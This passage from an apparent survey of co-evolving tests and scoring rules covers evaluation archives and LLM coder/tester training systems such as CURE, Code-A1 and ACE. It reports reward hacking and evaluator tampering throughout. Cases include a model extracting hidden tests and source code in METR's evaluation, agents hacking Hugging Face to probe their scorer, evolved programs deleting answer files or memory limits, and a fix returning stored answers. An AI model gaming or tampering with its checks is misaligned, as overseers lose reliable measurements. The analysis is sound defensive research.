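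A hall of fame makes forgetting less likely but doesn't rule it out. De Jong notes that such archives select opponents for how well they perform, although how much they reveal about the candidates is what matters. Discarding uninformative tests is risky too. In the two-strain model, strain A passes only class a tests and strain B passes only class b tests. If every candidate belongs to A, class a tests defeat none of them, so the search might drop those tests. The first B candidate to appear then passes every remaining test, appears to dominate A and replaces it, and the population loses the ability to pass class a tests.

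Rosin's covering algorithm, like Olsson's method for sorting networks, alternates between the two sides, each time looking for a strategy that beats every archived opponent. With unlimited storage, it is guaranteed not to lose earlier progress, but it stops progressing if no single strategy can beat all the archived opponents, as on the majority task.

De Jong's Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive works even if no candidate can pass every test. It never discards a test, and it discards a candidate only when another dominates it, which requires doing at least as well on every stored test. Once an archived candidate passes a group of stored tests, the archive will therefore always contain a candidate that passes the whole group. A new candidate enters only if no archived candidate dominates it or has identical results. A new test enters if it shows that a candidate deserves a place, or if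 a new candidate passes every archived test but fails the new one. This second rule can admit a test that every candidate fails, which helps expose flaws they all share.

On the rounded version of the number game with three positions, this archive's average over 50 runs improved steadily for 10,000 generations. The same search without the archive got worse.

### What an archive does to a cycle

Suppose the two-strain search scores every candidate on only one archived test of each class. A and B candidates both get half marks, so neither has an advantage and their shares stop swinging, but neither improves. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, illustrate the missing step with a robot that learns to dodge left. When its opponent adapts, the robot can switch to dodging right and lose its old skill, or it can learn to do both. However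 well a search chooses opponents, it can't keep both skills unless its candidates can represent both. Their method evolves neural networks that can grow, so a new skill needn't overwrite an old one.

Suppose a candidate C then appears that passes both classes. It gets full marks while A and B get half, so the ratio of C to everything else doubles each generation. Starting from one in a million, C makes up half the population after 20 generations.

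C would usually spread even without an archive, but once it had taken over, class b tests could disappear by chance. A mutant that passes only class a tests would then score as well as C and could replace it. The cycle could begin again when class b tests returned. With both tests in the archive, that mutant scores half as much as C, so selection removes it.

Mixing old and current tests, as a hall of fame does, is less effective. If half of each candidate's score comes from a balanced archive and half from the current tests, small swings between A and B still grow, though by a factor of about 1.22 per generation instead of 1.41.

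The guarantee requires more and more testing, because De Jong's test archive grew throughout his experiment and new candidates must face every stored test. He tried to limit the archive's size by keeping several layers of candidates and only the tests that separate them, but he showed that no fixed number of layers can rule out losses. A layered version still made sustained progress on the rounded game with small archives.

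An archive also can't store a test that the search never generates. If there are finitely many candidates and tests, and the search has a nonzero chance of generating each one, De Jong's method is certain to reach the best set of candidates eventually, but this may take a very long time. If a 32-input network fails on only one string, a search that draws strings at random needs about four billion draws on average to find it.

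### Free lunches

The choice of which contests to run can matter even without any knowledge of the problem. This is surprising because, under the "no free lunch" theorems for ordinary optimisation, all search algorithms that never repeat a trial perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), proved that this equality can fail when a search trains a champion and we judge the champion by its worst result against any opponent.

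The argument depends on judging each candidate by its worst result. Once a candidate scores lower against one opponent than another candidate's known minimum, testing it further is pointless. An algorithm that skips those tests performs better on average than one that doesn't.

Suppose a search has three candidates and two tests, and all 64 possible tables of passes and failures are equally likely. It gets two trials, each running one candidate on one test, before it picks a champion. One method always gives the first candidate both tests, and picks another candidate if it fails either. Its champion passes both tests in 28 of the 64 tables. A better method switches to the second candidate if the first fails its first test, and its champion passes both tests in 32. Ordinary optimisation would miss this difference because it only asks whether either trial produced a pass, and both methods achieve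 that in 48 tables.

The result compares averages over all possible tables, most of which have no pattern to exploit, so it doesn't show that hostile tests beat random ones, or that co-evolution beats ordinary search on problems people care about. Wolpert and Macready also argue that free lunches disappear in typical biological co-evolution, where no champion emerges to face a later opponent. In *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, Service and Tauritz (2008) still considered it an open question which classes of co-evolution have free lunches, and proposed classifying algorithms by their solution concepts to answer it.

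### Programs evolved against their predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a growing history of opponents produces more general ability. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash each other. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and mutated the warriors. In each round, the search evolved a new warrior to fight all the previous champions at once, and the winner joined them. Within a round, the search kept the best warrior of each behavioural type to preserve variety.

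For comparison, the researchers ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these human warriors, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior could win or draw against only 27.9% of them, which suggests that each evolved warrior had adapted narrowly to its own opponent.

The researchers then made 96 runs of many rounds, starting each run from a different human warrior. They measured a champion's generality as the share of 317 human warriors it beat or drew with, and used these results for nothing else. Average generality rose over the rounds, so beating past opponents tended to mean real progress here. One evolved warrior beat about 80% of the human ones.

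However, generality also rose when each new warrior fought only the previous champion, so the gain doesn't depend on a long history of opponents. Even in those runs, each round's search started with all the earlier champions, which may have preserved some of their abilities. Later rounds also build on more total search, and Kumar and colleagues don't separate that effect from the effect of changing opponents.

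A longer history had a clearer effect on cycling. The researchers counted cycles of three champions in which each beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Runs that used the last ten champions had 77% fewer cycles than runs that used only the last one. The remaining cycles are unsurprising under this solution concept, because a warrior's score is its total from a battle with all its opponents together. A new champion can therefore have the highest total and still lose to a predecessor in a direct match.

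## Which kinds of gaming can new test cases not catch?

The methods so far change which tests a candidate faces, but they all rely on the scoring rule to mark each test correctly. The table G records those marks, with G(x, t) = 1 if the rule accepts candidate x's output on test t and 0 if it rejects it. Let C(x, t) be 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. A test can expose a flaw in x only if the output is wrong and the rule rejects it, so that C(x, t) = G(x, t) = 0.

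When gaming relies on a coverage gap, there is a test that the candidate fails, and the search only has to find it. New tests cannot catch a candidate whose bad outputs the scoring rule accepts on every possible test. Its average and worst scores are both 1, however the search chooses or weights the tests. Every test scores zero against this candidate, so there are no partly successful tests from which better ones could evolve.

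Hostile tests can even help a program that the rule always accepts, because they lower the scores of competing programs. Suppose a genuine sorting program fails on the same four binary strings as the network without (2,3). It scores 75% on random binary strings, so the always-accepted program scores 1.33 times as much. If half the tests are strings that expose the flaw, the genuine program's score falls to 50% and the always-accepted program scores twice as much.

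De Jong's archive would make this worse. The program that always passes dominates any candidate that fails a stored test, so the archive discards those candidates. If a perfect sorting program appeared later, its results would match the stored program's, and the archive would reject it as a duplicate.

Hillis's experiment avoided all of these problems because his networks could only rearrange their inputs, and a computer can easily check whether the result is sorted.

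### A repair that returned an empty list

Ordinary programs have more freedom. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives an example involving GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each repair by how many tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg's repair passed by making the program return an empty list every time.

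An order check compares each number in the output with the next one. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so it passes whatever the input was. Longer or more awkward inputs would therefore not have exposed the repair, even if they had evolved to make programs fail.

A better rule also compares the output with the input. The table shows which possible outputs each of three rules accepts for the input 3, 1, 2, 1.

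| Output | Ascending order | Ascending order and same length as the input | Ascending order and same values, each the same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Checking the length catches the program that returns an empty list, but not one that fills the list with zeros. The last rule accepts only the correct output for any list of numbers. With it, one non-empty test catches the empty-list program, and hostile tests become useful again because any wrong output they provoke lowers the program's score.

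Hostile tests do harm if the rule makes the opposite error and rejects correct outputs. Suppose it requires each number to be larger than the one before and doesn't check the length. It then rejects 1, 1, 2, 3, so every correct program fails on any list with a repeated value. Four random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 include a repeat only about 0.6% of the time, so random tests would rarely trigger the error. But evolving tests score highly when candidates fail, so lists with repeats would spread. A program that sorts the numbers and deletes repeats would pass every test and could take over the population.

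New tests can stop gaming when the scoring rule is sound. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. The experiment always alternated food and poison, and some networks scored well by eating every other object, whatever it was. The rule scored each choice correctly, so presenting the objects in random order removed the shortcut.

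### The same errors in language-model search

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes a case much like the empty list. A KV cache holds intermediate results that a language model reuses as it processes text. The 2026 study evolved programs that decide which entries to keep when there is room for only a fixed number. The evaluator didn't check how many entries a program returned, and the search produced a program that exploited this. The researchers then required programs to return exactly the fixed number of entries. Running the programs on different texts would not have enforced that limit.

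In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the study of AlphaEvolve users, a mathematician reported a program that created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve's programs are written in Python, where asking for an object's length can run code that belongs to the object. A candidate can therefore give the evaluator a false length without altering the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve protects. This is a scoring-rule error because the unaltered function accepts an output it should reject. New inputs wouldn't catch this, since the program could return the same type of list for all of them. Some mathematical searches have no inputs to vary, because they look for a single object, such as an arrangement of spheres around a central one. One remedy is to convert the output into plain numbers before measuring it.

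Cheng, Liu and colleagues (*Let the Barbarians In*, 2025) encountered all three kinds of gaming when they used language models to evolve programs for ten problems in computer systems.

| Problem | How candidates gamed the score | Kind of gaming | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various | hard-coded behaviour to suit a narrow set of workloads | coverage gap | varied workloads and a separate validation set |
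| Balancing the load of a model made of many "experts" (specialised parts) | gave zero weight to 97% of the experts | scoring-rule error | require at least one copy of every expert |
| Improving a team of AI agents | removed the agent that checked the others' work | scoring-rule error | don't let candidates remove the checking stage |
| Placing AI models on graphics processors | deleted the memory limit | tampering | don't let candidates edit the limit |

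New tests directly address only the hard-coded solutions. A scheduling program tuned to one pattern of available machines may do badly on another, and a hostile search could look for such patterns. Cheng and colleagues recommend varied workloads for this reason, but their evidence is weak. They write in the main text that training on a single pattern harmed performance on unseen workloads, but in the appendix they cite for this, they compare 3% of the training set with the full set and describe similar results for both.

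In the expert load-balancing example, the score rewarded an even load but didn't require every expert to be available. A solution that used only a few experts could still have spread the load evenly among them on new workloads, so the evaluator also needed to require that every expert be available.

The team of agents lost marks for each failure that an automatic judge found, including failures in checking. A team with no checking stage can't have checking failures on any task, so removing the stage avoided that penalty. It also made the team worse on an independent measure, the share of a set of programming tasks completed. The original team completed 40%, the version without the checking agent completed 30%, and an evolved version with better checking completed 53%.

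### When a candidate can reach the evaluator

A program that tampers with the scoring can receive a score that has nothing to do with its answers. Lehman and colleagues describe a search that compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. This comparison would have caught the empty list, but programs could tamper with the files. One program deleted them, and the scoring function then gave perfect marks to every program, so the scores no longer provided a basis for selection.

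Tampering that benefits only one candidate can also do lasting damage. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a program with an inflated score can become the main parent of later programs and spread its trick through the population. The paper's search system, Vesper, uses a second AI agent to inspect each program that passes the evaluation, and does not let suspected cheats reproduce.

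Restricting which code the language model can edit prevents some tampering, but only if the software rejects edits elsewhere. In the model-placement problem, the language model could rewrite the whole file, and one program deleted the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on. Cheng and colleagues recommend allowing only small edits within a marked section of the code, which would protect the limit. But the study of KV caches found that OpenEvolve, one of the systems Cheng and colleagues used, did not enforce the markers when applying such edits.

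Separating the candidate from the evaluator is a stronger protection, and it covers both old and new tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, rebuilds each agent's program from its source code and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score. The evaluator also stops all the agent's processes before calculating the score.

Keeping tests secret doesn't help if a candidate can extract them. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR counts both as cheating, along with other ways of exploiting evaluation bugs or using methods the task forbids. METR detected cheating more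 often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating it detected.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
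| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task properly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the confidence interval is so wide. None of the three methods corrects for cheating that METR failed to detect.

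More tasks would narrow the statistical uncertainty, but they wouldn't show what the model could have done on the tasks where it cheated. To find that out, METR would need to repeat those tasks with the loopholes closed.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

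### Could the scoring rule evolve too?

If a fixed scoring rule is the problem, one could evolve the rule along with the tests, but the search would then need a way to decide which of two rules is better.

Rewarding rules for making candidates fail, as Hillis rewarded parasites, doesn't work because a rule that rejects everything would win. If rules are rewarded when candidates pass, a rule that accepts everything wins, and both populations score well even if the candidates don't sort correctly. Choosing the rule that agrees most with the others preserves any error that most rules share. For example, if most rules check only that the numbers are in order, the majority will accept an empty list.

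Rewarding rules for telling candidates apart fails because reversing all of a rule's decisions leaves the number of distinctions unchanged, so a wrong rule can earn as much as a right one. Suppose ten programs try to sort the same list, and one gives the correct output while nine return an empty list. A rule that accepts only the correct output separates one program from the other nine, which makes nine distinctions. A rule that accepts only empty lists also makes nine. The same reward works for tests because a trusted scoring rule already determines which outputs should pass.

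The missing information has to come from outside the competition, for example from outputs that someone already knows to be right or wrong. For the input 3, 1, 2, 1, marking the empty list as wrong exposes the rule that checks only order. Distinguishing the other two rules in the earlier table takes another example, such as marking 0, 0, 0, 0 as wrong. Choosing these examples is also a testing problem, in which the rules are the candidates being tested. A hostile search could propose outputs that expose a bad rule, but a person or a trusted program would still have to determine whether each output was right.

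*Gaia2* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks in a changing environment, checks its scoring system in this way. The researchers take actions they know to be correct, alter some so that they stay correct and others so that they become wrong, and check whether the scoring system tells the two apart. When they used an earlier version of the system to train an agent, the agent learned to include increasingly complicated code in its answers, which led the language model acting as judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this. Vesper's inspecting agent could have similar weaknesses, so its judgements need checking too.

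Developers can also look for loopholes before they use a scoring rule. *Multi-step SWE* tested its own scoring systems with submissions designed to earn marks without doing the work. AlphaEvolve's interface includes an AI critic that checks a proposed experiment for known ways of gaming it. The mathematicians found the critic useful, but gaming remained common. They often ran a short experiment, looked at what it produced and restarted it with a revised evaluation. The candidates prompted these revisions, but the mathematicians decided which ones were improvements.

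Even when a solution scores higher under a new rule, someone still has to judge whether it does what was intended. Lehman and colleagues describe how Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. To rule out motionless towers, he then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures scored nearly ten times better, but when he watched them, he saw that they had exploited the new rule by becoming long poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

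Another search in the same collection looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. It put every atom at the same point, which the physicists' energy model allowed. The physicists corrected the model, and the next search's result broke a different physical law. They could reject both results because they knew physics that the scoring rule left out.

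## Do co-evolving tests help language models write correct code?

A language model that writes programs (the coder) can replace Hillis's networks, and one that writes tests (the tester) can replace his parasites. Both can learn by reinforcement learning. The coder writes several programs for a problem, and each program gets a reward R that depends on its results on some tests. Training then makes the coder more likely to write programs like those with higher rewards. The tester learns in the same way but is rewarded for exposing faults.

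A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each output only with others written for the same prompt. An output's advantage is A = (R − mean)/(standard deviation), where R is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If every program for a problem earns the same reward, no program has an advantage and the coder learns nothing from that problem, so disengagement is a danger here too.

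### Tests with wrong answers

Hillis's parasites only had to supply numbers to sort, because a computer could check any output. Most programming problems have no such simple check, so a test needs an expected output as well as an input. A tester can get this output wrong. If it gives a sorting program the list 3, 1, 2, 1 and expects 1, 2, 3, every correct program fails. A tester rewarded only for failures would do well by writing wrong expected outputs, which is much easier than finding real faults.

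Such errors are common. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write tests to block known wrong fixes to real software, and 61.9% of the tests failed on the correct fix. Running each test on a trusted solution catches these errors, but only if that solution is correct. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, give the example of a function that should return a sorted list without changing the original. If the tester copies the expected behaviour from a program that does change the original, code with the same fault will pass the test.

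Checking the tests may matter more than how the models are rewarded. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a proposer wrote small Python programs and a solver predicted their output. Without a filter that ran the proposer's examples to check them, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward design the researchers tried. Valid examples can still be unhelpful. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) trains one model both to add bugs to correct programs and to fix them. When rewards depended only on test results, the bugs could become less realistic, so the researchers tied them to reference examples.

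### CURE: one model in both roles

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The problem also comes with ground-truth tests, whose expected outputs are assumed to be correct, and a program's reward is the number of these tests it passes.

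CURE scores programs with a fixed set of ground-truth tests. The tester responds to the programs, but the tests it generates don't affect their reward, so CURE has only half of Hillis's arms race. A program that exploits a gap in the ground-truth tests keeps its full reward, however good the generated tests become.

To score the generated tests, CURE treats a program as correct if it passes every ground-truth test and as wrong otherwise. The reward for a test is then:

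- the number of wrong programs that fail it, if all the correct programs pass it
- minus the number of wrong programs that pass it, if any correct program fails it

Here are some possible rewards when 4 of the 16 programs are correct.

| Generated test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Exposes most faults | 4 | 2 | 10 |
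| Wrong output that few programs give | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong output that many programs give | 0 | 9 | −9 |

CURE needs no reference solutions, but the ground-truth tests still supply outside knowledge of what is right. That knowledge no longer protects against wrong tests on problems that none of the 16 programs solves. The formula then scores a test highest if every program fails it, even if the test's expected output is wrong.

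After training, the model can also use its tests to choose between its own programs, by picking the one that passes the most. Wang and colleagues worked out when this favours a correct program over a wrong one. Let p be the share of tests with right expected outputs, a the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. If correct programs pass all the right tests and none of the wrong ones, their average lead per test is:

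μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

With enough independent tests, the correct program almost certainly wins if μ is positive. In one experiment, a was 36.5% and b was 9.1%, so μ is positive when more than about 12.5% of the tests are right. Most of the tests can be wrong because a wrong program rarely gives the same wrong output as the test.

The danger is that the programs and tests share a mistake, which is plausible when one model writes both. If it writes both as if sorting a list removed repeats, the faulty programs will pass the faulty tests. If b were 100% and a were unchanged, more than 61% of the tests would have to be right.

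The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 4,500 problems from CodeContests, and called the resulting models ReasonFlux-Coder. The table averages their scores on five benchmarks: LiveBench, MBPP, LiveCodeBench, Codeforces and a held-out part of CodeContests.

| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests that are right | 27% | 60% | 40% | 83% |
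| Single programs that are correct | 30% | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| Correct after choosing from 16 programs | 37% | 46% | 45% | 54% |

The benchmark tests weren't used in training, so they are a reasonably independent measure of the programs. But the improvement in single programs could come largely from ordinary training on the ground-truth tests. CURE did better than a version trained only to write programs when both had trained for 100 steps. The researchers attribute this to the coder-only model's poor tests, which made it worse at choosing between programs. The two versions also used different amounts of computation, because CURE spends part of each step generating tests and learning from them.

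In another experiment, they trained the 14-billion-parameter model on either ground-truth tests or tests generated by an already trained 4-billion-parameter ReasonFlux-Coder. The model improved by similar amounts in both cases. Generated tests can therefore replace ground-truth tests, at least when the tester has itself been trained on ground-truth tests, but this experiment doesn't show that generated tests are better. The tester also stayed fixed, so its tests could not adapt to the coder.

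Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, changed the tester's reward in a similar system called CoVer. They reward a test for how much its result reveals about the share of ground-truth tests that a program passes. Suppose two programs pass six of seven ground-truth tests and two others pass two of seven. A generated test that only the better pair passes earns one bit of information, and one that all four pass earns nothing. A test that only the worse pair passes is equally informative, so a separate rule sets its reward to zero. Unlike CURE's reward, this one still favours sound tests when no program is completely correct.

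CoVer's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.9% on single programs, 1.4 percentage points above CURE, and its 14-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9%, 0.8 points above. The comparison is approximate because the two papers used different numbers of problems from some benchmarks. CoVer also rewards programs based only on ground-truth tests, so improving the generated tests still can't remove an undeserved reward.

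### Code-A1: two models with opposing rewards

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Hillis's design because its coder earns rewards for passing the generated tests. A separate tester reads each program before writing tests for it. The coder and tester start as copies of the same Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct model, with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters.

The system runs a reference solution on every input the tester proposes and replaces any wrong expected output with the right one. It then scores programs on the corrected test, so the coder never loses marks for the tester's mistake. The tester loses credit for it instead.

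The researchers separated the roles to prevent what they call self-collusion. A single model that could read its own programs might write trivial tests, because the reward for passing them would make up for the penalty for weak testing. Suppose all the new tests are valid, there are no past tests to consider, and a program passes a share N of the new tests. Code-A1's formulas then give the coder a reward of N and the tester a reward of 0.5 + 0.5(1 − N). A model that received both rewards would get 1 + 0.5N, so it would do best by making N as large as possible.

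This argument depends on how training combines the rewards. If training compares tests only with other tests for the same program, a trivial test still scores below a harder one, and the coder's gain doesn't reinforce the trivial test. The researchers' self-play baseline hides the programs from the tester to prevent collusion, so their comparison doesn't show whether collusion would happen if the tester could see them. Even with separate models, a coder could gain by adding comments that steer the tester towards easy cases, although training would then reward the tester for learning to ignore them.

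Code-A1 also stores tests that earlier programs failed. Let H be a program's pass rate on the stored tests for its problem, N its average pass rate on new tests, and V the share of new tests that are valid. The rewards are:

Coder: ½(H + N)

Tester: αV + (1 − α) × ½(H − N + 1)

In the tester's formula, N is the program's pass rate on the group of tests being scored. The weight α balances validity against difficulty. The table shows the effect of α when the program passes 60% of the stored tests.

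| New tests | Pass rate | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with right outputs | 100% | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Hard, with right outputs | 20% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Hard, with wrong outputs that the system corrects | 20% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The tester isn't rewarded for getting the outputs right when α = 0, or for writing hard tests when α = 1. In the experiments, it ended up writing trivial tests at α = 1. The researchers used 0.5, which gave the best results for both models.

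### Does the tester need to keep changing?

The next table gives average scores on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, three benchmarks whose tests were not part of the reward. The researchers trained one set of models on fixed tests written by people, a control that Hillis's paper lacked.

| Model size | Before training | Fixed human-written tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
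| 3B | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7B | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 beat training with fixed tests at every model size, but only by 0.35 to 1.01 percentage points. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so we can't tell whether differences this small would recur. Training with fixed tests also achieved most of the improvement over the starting models.

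The two versions also used different amounts of computation. The coder had the same number of passes through the data in both, but Code-A1 also trained a second model and ran up to 40 new tests on each program. More tests might have helped even if they had been random. Self-play partly controls for this because it also ran many generated tests on each program, but its single model had to learn to write both code and tests.

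A further experiment with the smallest model separated the effect of good tests from the effect of tests that keep adapting. The researchers trained a new coder on a fixed set of tests from the trained tester. It averaged 56.75%, compared with 56.95% for full co-evolution and 56.23% for human-written tests. Most of Code-A1's small advantage therefore remained when the tests no longer adapted to the coder. By contrast, tests that kept adapting made a large difference in Pagie and Mitchell's experiment on the majority task.

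However, hiding the programs from the tester during training reduced the average to 55.00%. Seeing programs may teach the tester which mistakes are common, and tests for common mistakes would also be useful to a new coder. The researchers describe a program that finds every set of three numbers with a given sum, which passed all the human-written tests but could list the same triplet twice. The trained tester found the fault with the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a target of 0. This is the kind of coverage gap that Hillis's parasites could expose, though one example doesn't show how often the tester closes such gaps.

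The tester also remained unreliable without the reference solution. After training, the 7-billion-parameter version gave correct outputs only about 37% of the time on a separate benchmark of test writing.

Code-A1's largest model scored 70.72% on the same three coding benchmarks where CURE's 14-billion-parameter model scored 68.05%. This difference doesn't show that separate models work better, because Code-A1 started from a model specialised for programming that already scored 68.35%.

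### A replay store and a validity check

Code-A1's store of past tests, the Mistake Book, resembles an archive but gives a weaker guarantee than De Jong's, which never discards tests. The system adds one to a test's count each time a program fails it, subtracts one each time a program passes, and deletes the test when the count reaches zero. The coder can then lose the ability that the test checked, and the loss will go undetected until the tester produces a similar test again.

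The store also had few chances to affect training, because 111 steps of 256 problems each made only about three passes through the 9,688 problems. Tests stored for a given problem could therefore affect only two later visits to it. Even so, training the smallest model without the store reduced its average score from 56.95% to 55.78%. Its HumanEval+ score fell by 3 percentage points, while its MBPP+ score rose slightly.

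Code-A1's validity term reduces the reward for tests with wrong answers, whereas Cartlidge's limit reduces it for parasites that win too often. A valid test that every program fails therefore still gets the highest reward in Code-A1. This keeps tests for faults that all the programs share, but it doesn't prevent disengagement.

The researchers argue that making the tester predict the output also prevents impossible tests, because the tester must be able to work out the answer itself. When they let the reference solution supply every output instead, the coder's average barely changed, from 56.95% to 56.59%. The tester became much worse at writing complete tests, and its outputs were right in only about 11% of cases. The requirement clearly helps train the tester, but its benefit to the coder is uncertain.

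### ACE: tests without expected outputs

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) avoids wrong answers in the tests by having the tester write only inputs. A program passes a generated test if it finishes normally within its time and memory limits, whatever it outputs. One model again writes both the programs and the tests, with a separate set of trainable parameters for each role. In every round it writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs per problem.

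This scoring rule can find crashes and endless loops, but it accepts any wrong output. A program that always prints 0 would pass every generated test. ACE therefore uses ground-truth tests as well when choosing which programs to learn from. If g is the share of ground-truth tests a program passes and c the share of generated tests it completes without failing, its score is:

s = 0.6g + 0.4c

To qualify, a program needs g of at least 0.8 and c of at least 0.3. ACE trains the coder on at most the top two of the 16 programs for each problem.

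The formula can favour a program that hides its errors. Suppose program A passes every ground-truth test but crashes on half the generated inputs, and so scores 0.80. Program B fails a fifth of the ground-truth tests but scores 0.88 because it never crashes; it catches every error and prints something. A might be completely correct if its crashes came from invalid inputs that ACE had failed to filter out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to mask failures in this way.

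The tester learns to favour inputs that make some programs fail but not all. ACE treats an input that every program passes as undesirable, and discards an input that every program fails because it may be invalid. This also discards any test that exposes a fault shared by all the programs, as a strong limit on parasites does.

The researchers trained two models on CodeContests for five rounds. The table shows the share of single programs that were correct, and it also includes the ReasonFlux-Coder models from CURE.

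| Model | MBPP | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 25.6% | 41.7% | 32.4% |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-4B | 33.3% | 24.0% | 33.2% |
| ACE, 4B | 35.8% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B | 29.5% | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| ACE, 7B | 28.8% | 29.3% | 38.9% |

ACE improved both starting models on all three benchmarks and beat CURE's models in every case except MBPP at the 7-billion-parameter size. But the comparison with CURE depends heavily on how the models are evaluated. CURE's paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 66.3% on MBPP before further training, while ACE's paper reports 24.1% for the same model. A gap this large suggests that the prompts or the required output format affected the results, and a model can gain points by learning the format without getting better at programming.

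Of the three systems, ACE has the control closest to the one Hillis's experiment needed. Huang and colleagues replaced the trained adversarial tester with one that varied its prompts at random, keeping the data and computation the same. On CodeContests, the coder scored 30.7% with the random tester and 34.8% with the adversarial one.

But two oddities weaken this evidence. The full version of ACE scored 34.8% in this comparison and 46.7% in the main results, although both are for the 4-billion-parameter model after five rounds on the full training set. The lower figure is below the untrained model's 41.7%, and the paper doesn't explain why. Keeping the adversarial prompt without training the tester gave only 24.9%, worse than random tests. The benefit of adversarial tests is therefore smaller than a difference between two untrained testers.

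### Better code and less gaming

Higher benchmark scores are evidence of better code, but gaming can continue while they rise. Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 programs pass the training tests, and 10 of those 40 are wrong. After more training, 60 pass and 15 of them are wrong. Correct programs have risen from 30 to 45, but a quarter of the rewarded programs are still wrong. To find out whether co-evolving tests reduce gaming, we would need to compare the share of rewarded programs that are wrong under co-evolving tests and under fixed tests. The main comparisons for CURE, Code-A1 and ACE measure accuracy instead.

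*Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a similar measure. Among the programs that pass the visible tests, it counts the share that a monitor confirms as cheating, for example by copying specific values from those tests. Leaving out programs that fail the visible tests prevents a weak model from looking honest merely because it earned no rewards. The researchers don't count every failure on hidden tests as reward hacking, because a program can fail them through an ordinary mistake. Such a program was still rewarded for incorrect code, so it is useful to report the share that fail the hidden tests as well.

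Researchers could test directly whether co-evolving tests help by adding a co-evolving tester to the set-up in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). In that set-up, coding models earn rewards from an evaluator with known loopholes, and a strict evaluator checks their programs without affecting training. A growing gap between the two pass rates shows that undeserved rewards are increasing. The experiment would show whether the tester shrinks this gap, though new test inputs alone would not close loopholes in the scoring rule.

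Rajan measured how often wrong fixes were rewarded in data already used to train a coding agent. Every fix in the data had passed its tests. Rajan ran 873 of the fixes alongside the correct ones and found that 169 behaved differently on a case described in the original bug report. A language model reviewed these 169 and labelled 60 as wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. Other model reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the labels. One of the wrong fixes detected the random numbers used by the test and returned answers from a stored table.

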